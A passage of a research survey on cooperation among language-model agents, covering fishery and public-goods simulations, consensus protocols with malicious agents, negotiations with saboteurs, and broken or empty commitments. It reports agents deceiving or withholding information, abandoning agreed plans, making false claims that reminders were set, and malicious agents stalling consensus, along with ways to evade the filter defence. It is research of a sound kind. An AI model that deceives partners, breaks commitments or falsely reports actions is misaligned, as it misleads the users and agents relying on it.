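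| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The first four models, which are not reasoning models, became more cooperative over time. The reasoning model o1-mini left the group that used sanctions and eventually contributed nothing. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort, it swung between cooperation and free-riding, as o1-preview did.

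The researchers adapted a 2006 experiment in which human participants gave 18.3 tokens on average and nearly all eventually joined the group with sanctions. Those participants punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned the most.

A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, including what the punisher pays. This explains how o3-mini could contribute more but earn less at high effort than at low effort. Its payoff of 37.0 was below the 40 it would have earned in a group where nobody contributed or punished.

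These results don't show that sanctions caused the cooperation. The agents chose their own groups, so a model that was already likely to contribute may also have been more likely to join the group with sanctions.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can lead models to make choices that are individually rational but harm the group. The agents' explanations partly support this. One o1-mini agent correctly worked out that, without sanctions, it would earn most by giving nothing. The prompt set no goal, so the agent treated its own payoff as the goal.

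The comparison between models is weaker evidence. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and three of the five rows in the table are the same model at different settings. The reasoning models also differ from the others in training and size. Only the o3-mini comparison varies the amount of reasoning alone, and it goes against the conclusion, since the average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as effort increased. That isn't strong evidence either, because the high-effort result comes from a single run and more agents free-rode in it. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run.

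Later results are more favourable to reasoning, but they are mixed. Extended reasoning helped more of Rehm's groups survive fatal scarcity. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' power-reserve simulation, it helped Gemini but not GPT or Grok. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best in a simulated fishery where agents had to work out the payoffs themselves.

### Copying high earners and voting on a norm

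That fishery comes from *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Ten villagers share a lake and choose how much effort to put into fishing. Each must eat a fixed amount every day, and a run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so fishing too little can also end the run. The agents aren't told in the prompt how effort turns into income.

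Villagers see one another's effort and earnings. They can fine a neighbour, revise their own strategy and propose a policy for the village. They then vote on the proposals, and the winning text appears in everyone's next prompt. Each villager starts with an altruistic norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

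Gupta and colleagues ran seven models ten times per condition, for up to 50 rounds. When fish regrew slowly, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started with altruistic norms rather than selfish ones, while groups running on smaller models collapsed early with either. When fish regrew quickly, groups running on smaller models often did better with selfish norms, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

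In this richer lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. In one pair of examples, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villagers both began with a policy of maximum effort. The DeepSeek-R1 villagers had reduced this to 0.6 of the maximum by round 10, but the GPT-4o villagers took until round 30 to do the same. Faster adjustment may have helped DeepSeek-R1 groups last longer, but the two models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

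The researchers then removed parts of the design for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B.

| What agents could use | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither peers' results nor a shared policy | 16.2 |
| Peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Shared policy only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Seeing who earned most helped little, and agents lasted longer on average with the shared policy alone than with both the policy and the earnings information. A neighbour's high income can come from overfishing, so it is a poor guide to how much fishing the lake can sustain. GPT-4o was an exception, lasting only 16.7 rounds with the shared policy alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. The 32.3 figure is calculated from the overall average that Gupta and colleagues report.

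The study provides less evidence about punishment. Cooperation faded when the researchers switched punishment off, but they ran that test on simple rule-following programs, not language models. Their listed parameters also let agents punish at no loss to themselves, which removes the incentive to leave punishing to others.

### Telling agents they are friends or rivals

Experimenters can also change how agents regard one another without changing the rules. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* did this in GovSim by giving pairs of agents a score of 1 or −1 for attitude, trust or influence. For attitude, 1 meant kindness and affection, and −1 meant hostility and resentment.

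The prompt described every pair of agents in groups of three, but only four pairs in groups of five, arranged as a chain, a star around one agent or a branching tree. All the agents could still talk to one another. The researchers ran each condition five times on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

A score out of 100 combines the results. Survival time, the share of runs that survived and the avoidance of overuse each count for a quarter, and total catch and equality each count for an eighth. The table shows how much higher the score was in groups of three when all the ties were positive than when all were negative.

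| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81 | +81 | +82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +68 | +39 | +78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +37 | +37 | +38 |
| Qwen3 32B | +25 | +50 | −21 |

Of the twelve differences, all but Qwen's for attitude and influence are too large to be due to chance. Catch and equality together can account for at most 25 points, so most of GPT-4.1's gain must come from longer survival and less overuse. The combined score can't show whether friends divide the fish more equally than rivals.

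The benefit of friendly ties was much smaller when measured against a prompt that didn't mention relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly ties as with that prompt, which suggests that hostility had disrupted cooperation it would otherwise have achieved. Llama gained 41 points from friendly ties in a chain, 27 in a star and almost nothing in a tree. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen gained in some arrangements and lost in others. Even describing every relationship as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three, so a designer can't assume that a neutral description has no effect.

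Friendliness can make agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Three open models debated exam questions. Among the questions on which they first disagreed, the share that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer was 11 per cent with negative influence and 32 per cent with positive influence.

### Effects that recur and effects of the design

A limit that every agent can see helps most consistently. It worked as a leader's quota, as a policy chosen by vote and, in the original GovSim, as a sentence about what would happen if everyone fished too much. The benefit probably doesn't depend on one formula for how fish regrow, since these studies used different ones. However, there must be enough fish for a limit to help. The laws in Rehm's fishery, most often catch limits, made no detectable difference once fish became scarce.

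Two studies tested having agents learn from high earners, with poor results. It added little in Gupta and colleagues' simulated village, and it caused selfish agents to spread through large groups in Willis and colleagues' simulations.

The benefits of elections depend heavily on the candidates. Faulkner and colleagues put at least one prosocial candidate on every ballot, and voters could usually recognise it from its agenda. A group with only competitive candidates might gain nothing from voting.

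Whether sanctions deter free-riding depends on how much they take away. In the four-player example, if each punishment took away 1 token instead of 3, a free-rider punished by all three contributors would still earn 19, more than the 16 it would earn by contributing. Assigned relationships come closest to an instruction, because the prompt told agents to consider them in every decision. An agent that overfishes among declared enemies may simply be following its assigned role.

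## Whether agents reach agreements and keep them

A fishing quota protects a lake only if the agents agree on it and then keep to it. Suppose five agents are discussing a limit for a full lake, where each can safely catch 10 tons. They may still be arguing when it is time to fish, or they may stop talking while three of them think the limit is 10 tons and two think it is 12. They may all accept 15 tons, which is more than the lake can sustain. Or they may all accept 10 tons, and then one of them catches 20.

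A sound agreement has four properties: the group finishes, every member holds the same decision, the decision is permissible, and later actions comply with it. What counts as permissible depends on the task; for a delegate in a negotiation, it is a deal no worse than walking away. An "agreement rate" may measure only one or two of these properties, so it can be high even when deals are bad or later broken.

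### Settling on a number with nothing at stake

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested the first three properties in a simple task. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group must agree on one of these numbers. No agent gains or loses from the choice.

In every round, each agent proposes a number at the same time as the others and gives a short reason that everyone can read. The agents then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as a success only if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

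The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Of the 600 games without malicious agents, only 41.6 per cent succeeded.

| Games without malicious agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

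Most failures were stalls, in which the group ran out of time. Groups rarely agreed on a number that no agent had started with. A stall is safer than such an agreement because everyone can see that the group has not decided.

A simple rule would let the group agree in the second round. Every agent would propose its starting number in the first round and the lowest number proposed so far in the second. But the agents had no such rule. Their prompt told them to look at what most of the others were proposing, which is little help when everyone starts with a different number. They also all moved at the same time, so two agents that each tried to match the other could end up swapping numbers.

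Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Computer scientists call such agents Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Even one malicious agent made the success rate collapse, again mostly because runs stalled.

The stopping rule explains part of this. With four malicious agents, the group has twelve members and needs eight votes to stop. If the malicious agents vote to continue, as their prompt recommended, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, so a single hesitant one can block the decision. The rule can't explain the damage done by one malicious agent, because the group then needs only six votes out of nine and can stop even if two of the eight honest agents hesitate.

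The low rate of wrong agreements is also only weak evidence that the honest agents resist manipulation. The malicious agents were told that a stall counted as a win, so they didn't need to steer the group to a particular number. An attacker who wanted a specific outcome might behave differently.

### Trimming the extremes

Mathematicians solved a version of this problem decades ago. In a network where everyone can reach everyone else, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if

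N ≥ 3B + 1,

where N is the total number of agents and B the number of malicious ones. With 15 honest agents, this allows up to seven malicious ones. The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, not that agents will find it by talking.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, therefore gave the agents part of a classical procedure. Before each proposal, a program does the following:

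1. It collects the numbers that the agents proposed in the previous round.
2. It sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It removes the B lowest and the B highest.
4. It shows the model only what is left, and the model proposes its next number.

Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 24, and one malicious agent proposes 50. The program removes 18 and 50, and the honest agents see 20, 21, 23 and 24.

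The filter removes every number higher than all the honest proposals. If one survived, the B numbers removed from the top would be at least as high, so they would also have come from malicious agents. That would require B + 1 malicious agents, one more than there are. The same argument applies to numbers lower than every honest proposal. A malicious agent can still propose a number within the honest range, such as 22, but this does much less to drive the agents' proposals apart.

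Anand and Pappas tested the filter on 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B. Malicious agents tried to split the group by pulling some members towards 0 and others towards 50. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended on the same number, with ten runs per cell.

| Randomness setting | Malicious agents | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
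| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

With six malicious agents and no filter, the group failed every time, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

An organiser rarely knows how many agents are malicious, so Anand and Pappas also tested removing six numbers from each end regardless of how many were malicious. The group agreed in all ten runs whether there were four malicious agents, two or none. Without the filter, groups with no malicious agents agreed in six runs out of ten. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the filter also helps honest agents coordinate with each other, because removing twelve of the fifteen numbers leaves them few options to disagree over.

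These success rates are not comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues. Anand and Pappas ended every game after a fixed number of rounds, so the agents didn't have to vote to stop. They also counted agreement on any number as a success, even if no honest agent had started with it. These differences probably help explain why, in games without malicious agents, a 3-billion-parameter model did better than Qwen3-8B had.

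The attack was also easy to stop, because the malicious agents aimed for extreme values, which the filter removes, and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. The method also needs numbers that a program can sort, so it suits a catch limit or a budget better than a contract. Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose repeated filtering for the broader problem of unreliable agents swaying their neighbours towards wrong conclusions.

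### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

A group can choose an answer by discussing the question until enough members agree, or by discussing it for a while and then voting. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven procedures of these two kinds. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B, answered questions from six standard tests.

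Under the three consensus procedures, each agent indicated whether it agreed with the previous message. The discussion ended when more than 50 per cent, more than 66 per cent or all of the agents agreed, depending on the procedure. The four voting procedures were plurality, ranked, approval and cumulative voting. Under these, the agents began voting after the third round, and a tie led to another round.

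The table shows average scores out of 100. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which produced no decision in 59 per cent of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

| Test | Consensus | Voting | One agent, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.0 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 36.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 31.0 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
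| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 43.6 | 56.7 | 53.8 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.4 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 28.4 | 54.8 | 29.5 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions and voting suits reasoning tasks. They argue that consensus makes several agents check the same statement, which catches factual errors, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning until the end.

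The evidence for this rule is uneven. Voting's average lead of 13.2 points on the reasoning tests comes entirely from reading comprehension and murder mysteries, because the two methods tied on StrategyQA. Even within the reading test, consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer. On knowledge questions, consensus led by an average of only 2.8 points. Chance alone may produce gaps that large. With three agents, "more than 50 per cent" and "more than 66 per cent" both require two agents to agree, yet scores under these two rules differed by up to 3.5 points.

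Consensus groups also talked for fewer rounds than voting groups, averaging 1.42 compared with 3.38. Fast agreement saves computing time, but it may mean that the agents accepted the first plausible answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues' groups agreed within two rounds, whereas many of Berdoz and colleagues' groups failed to agree in fifty. The tasks differed in a way that matters for protocol design. Kaesberg and colleagues' agents could accept an answer that had already been proposed, and under two of the three rules it needed only two supporters. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, all the agents had to reach the same value while each was changing its own.

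*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on legal questions. Three agents read articles of Japanese law and decided whether a statement followed from them. For example, the law lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities, so the statement that the guardian may cancel such a purchase doesn't follow. The table shows average accuracy on three years of exam questions. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

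| Model | Best result for one agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The two larger models did better with consensus than with voting, while the two with 8 billion parameters did better with voting. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a strong model can find the error in another agent's argument, so pressure to agree works like peer review, but that a weak model gives in to the first or most common answer, so voting helps it stay independent. This matches the finding that smaller models conform more.

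The pattern is plausible but rests on few questions. The three exams had 264 questions, and Qwen3-8B's advantage under voting amounts to about six of them. Llama's advantage comes almost entirely from one of the three years. The comparison between models also matters less than how groups compare with a single agent. Llama groups did worse than a single Llama agent under both procedures, so the agents were agreeing with each other's mistakes. Discussion did not improve Qwen3-32B's results.

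Both studies found that accuracy tended to fall with longer discussion and rise with more agents. Each tested this on one 8-billion-parameter model, with the agents deciding by vote. Longer discussion gives agents time to copy one another, while adding agents brings more independent attempts at the question.

### Knowing whom to distrust

In a negotiation, an agent also has to judge whether the others want a deal at all. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues studied five parties negotiating over a series of projects. For example, a company might propose a building project to a ministry, local communities and advocacy groups. Each deal settles five issues, such as budget and location, and each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals.

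The parties take turns proposing a deal, which passes if four of the five accept. Each party has private scores and a threshold below which it should refuse. They play 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and one party secretly wants every game to end without a deal. Every game has a possible deal that all four honest parties could accept, so they never need the saboteur's vote.

After each game, the agents gave every other party a trust score from 0 to 1 and carried these scores into the next game. They soon identified the saboteur. In the main setting, honest agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game.

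This knowledge alone helped them little. The table shows how often Grok agents reached a deal in two settings with different numbers of hard bargainers. Hard bargainers are honest agents whose prompt told them to hold out for more than their threshold. The ranges cover results from three ways of calculating trust.

| What the agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
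| Nothing about trust | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Their trust scores | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Random scores and advice on using them | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Their trust scores and advice on using them | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

Trust scores alone never raised the rate significantly. Adding advice on how to use them when proposing and voting raised it by up to 23 points over having no scores. The advice may have helped even with random scores, but that 10-point gain could be due to chance. Gemini identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok under some methods but benefited less, gaining at most 16 points.

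Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of this information the trust–agreement gap:

gap = best possible agreement rate with the same scores − actual agreement rate.

The "best possible" deal rate is the highest that any instruction about trust could produce with the same model. Nobody can try every instruction, but any that raises the rate gives a minimum for the gap. With one hard bargainer and one way of calculating trust, Grok agents reached a deal in 35.5 per cent of games. When the researchers replayed the same scores with the advice, the rate rose to 66.0 per cent. The gap was at least 30.5 points, so better use of the scores could have avoided at least 47 per cent of the failures. With two hard bargainers, the measured gaps were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

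The voting rule helps explain why the information was wasted. One refusal can't block a deal, but if the saboteur rejects it, all four honest parties have to accept it. Without trust scores, hard bargainers running on Grok rejected about three-quarters or more of the offers that met their own threshold. One honest agent reasoned that a distrusted party would refuse, so the deal would fail however the agent voted. This was a mistake, because a refusal by the saboteur makes each honest vote more important.

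More agreement isn't always better. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two-thirds of those deals at least one agent accepted terms below its own threshold, which was not permissible. Sarker and colleagues therefore concentrated on Grok and Gemini with reasoning switched on, which never accepted such deals in the games without trust scores.

### Four reasons for a broken agreement

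Agents can reach a valid agreement and still fail to carry it out. Many experiments can't show this, because a program carries out the agreement or, as in Project Deal, people do. Where agents act for themselves, an agent may promise to take 10 tons of fish and then take 20 for any of several reasons.

| Cause | What went wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | The agent chose to break its word for its own gain | A penalty larger than the gain |
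| Forgetting | The promise played no part when the agent chose its catch | A reminder of the exact terms at the moment of decision |
| Misunderstanding | The agent thought it had promised something else | Written terms that every member confirms |
| Incapacity | The agent had no means of doing what it promised | A check of its tools before anyone relies on the promise |

The right response to a broken agreement depends on why the agent broke it. A reminder won't stop an agent that intends to cheat. Sanctions aimed at free-riders would also punish honest agents that misread the terms, and a fine won't help an agent that lacks a tool it needs to keep the agreement.

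The catch of 20 tons alone doesn't show why the agent broke the agreement, so researchers also need to know what it intended. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents record a private intention, make a public announcement and then act. If the private intention contradicts the announcement, the agent planned the breach. If the two match and only the action differs, the agent changed its mind or lost track. This method works only if the written intention is a fair guide to what drives the agent's choice.

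### Agents that abandon their own plan

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* measures how often agents drop a commitment. Pairs of agents exchange up to five messages each about a shared supply of materials, then choose their purchases separately. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, both get nothing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

A round counts as agreement abandonment if an agent publicly states a plan specific enough for its partner to rely on, then does something materially different without first announcing a change. The partner doesn't need to have accepted the plan. Abandonment occurred in 17.1 per cent of 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7 per cent of the rounds where the pair ordered too much.

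The definition covers more than broken agreements and can include statements that many people would not consider promises, such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone". But the 17.1 per cent is a share of all rounds, including any in which nobody made a commitment, so the share of commitments that agents abandoned could be higher. A language model labelled the rounds. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good enough for a rough estimate.

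In one round, the supply was 10 units of stone and 10 of wood. Agent B proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. Agent A accepted. The deal allocated the whole supply and would have earned each agent 9 points.

When the program asked B for its order, B worked out its best purchase from scratch. It noted that 10 wood would let it complete its project twice and earn 18 points, so it ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. The two agents had ordered 12 wood in total, so both earned nothing.

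B's private reasoning includes the discussion of stone but not the wood split that B had proposed. There is no sign that B meant to deceive A, and B lost 9 points as well. B most likely forgot the promise, although the prospect of 18 points may have made it easier to overlook.

In another case, an agent proposed to take 6 of 10 stone, and its partner agreed and ordered 4. The agent then calculated that it could earn 27 points with all 10 and announced, too late for its partner to respond, that it would take them. This looks like bad faith, but the agent also wrote that its partner could still get stone. It apparently did not understand that orders totaling more than the supply would leave both with nothing.

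The researchers also tested whether misunderstanding led agents to abandon commitments, by showing Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before the talks began. The share of rounds in which the agents held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent, but the abandonment rate hardly changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. Most abandoned commitments in these pairs therefore weren't caused by confusion about what the other side needed. Repeating the agreed quantities in the final prompt would test whether forgetting was the main cause.

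### Promises with nothing behind them

Agents sometimes promise later action that nothing in their tools or set-up can carry out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment. For example, an agent that runs only when its user writes can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow" unless it has a scheduler.

An agent may be unable to keep a promise because it lacks the necessary tool (it promises to email a summary but can't send email), because it won't be running at the right time, or because the promise depends on someone it can't instruct, such as a colleague who is supposed to call back. Each of these problems can be detected as soon as the promise is made. For example, a program can compare the promise with the agent's list of tools.

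The study used 293 requests for reminders, monitoring and other later action. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no description of their set-up, failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. They made empty promises in 37.2 per cent and false claims, such as saying that a reminder was set, in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged the responses.

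The automatic judge was stricter than human annotators. After removing the failures that the annotators would probably have rejected, Tang and colleagues still estimated the open models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

Agents don't always use the tools they have. When the open models had a scheduler, they didn't call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, and the table shows the change in percentage points for each.

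| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can and can't do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting worked best, but it makes the reply honest without making the agent set the reminder.

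These promises were made to users, but the same problem could arise when agents negotiate with each other. An agent may promise delivery by Friday with no way to instruct the warehouse, or promise to fish less next month and have no record of the promise by then. The other side could ask for evidence that the agent has already taken the necessary step, such as a confirmed booking, before giving anything in return.

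### Saying nothing

An agent can also mislead others without breaking a promise. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a settlement where they gathered resources and could write to one another freely. The prompts gave the agents goals through a story and didn't mention deception or strategy. The results cover 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

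| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| Shared | 28.65% |
| Opposed | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

Surprisingly, agents with a shared goal had the highest rate of deceptive messages, partly because agents with opposed goals often stopped writing and hoarded resources. The difference between the two groups was much larger per opportunity to write than per message. For example, suppose that over 100 rounds an agent with a shared goal sends 90 messages and one with an opposed goal sends 30. At the rates in the table, the first sends about 26 deceptive messages and the second about 6.

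The researchers judged each message for deception and separated rounds in which the agent had planned to deceive from those in which it deceived on impulse. The deception was planned in about 19 per cent of these rounds when agents shared goals and in about 80 per cent when their goals were opposed. Most planned deception involved withholding information, and 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message.

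The 28.65 per cent figure may overstate deception. Agents that want the same thing gain little by misleading one another, so some of these messages may be errors or exaggerations that the classification counted as deception. But fabrication increased two- to sevenfold from early to late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down, which suggests that the rate responds to pressure and is not just a constant level of error.

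It is hard to police an agent that stays silent, because an agent that promised nothing has broken no agreement. A protocol can make silence detectable by requiring each agent to report specific facts every round, such as how much it holds and how much it took. Failing to report would then be a breach, and a program could check the reported figures against its own records. GovSim's mayor in effect does this by announcing every catch.
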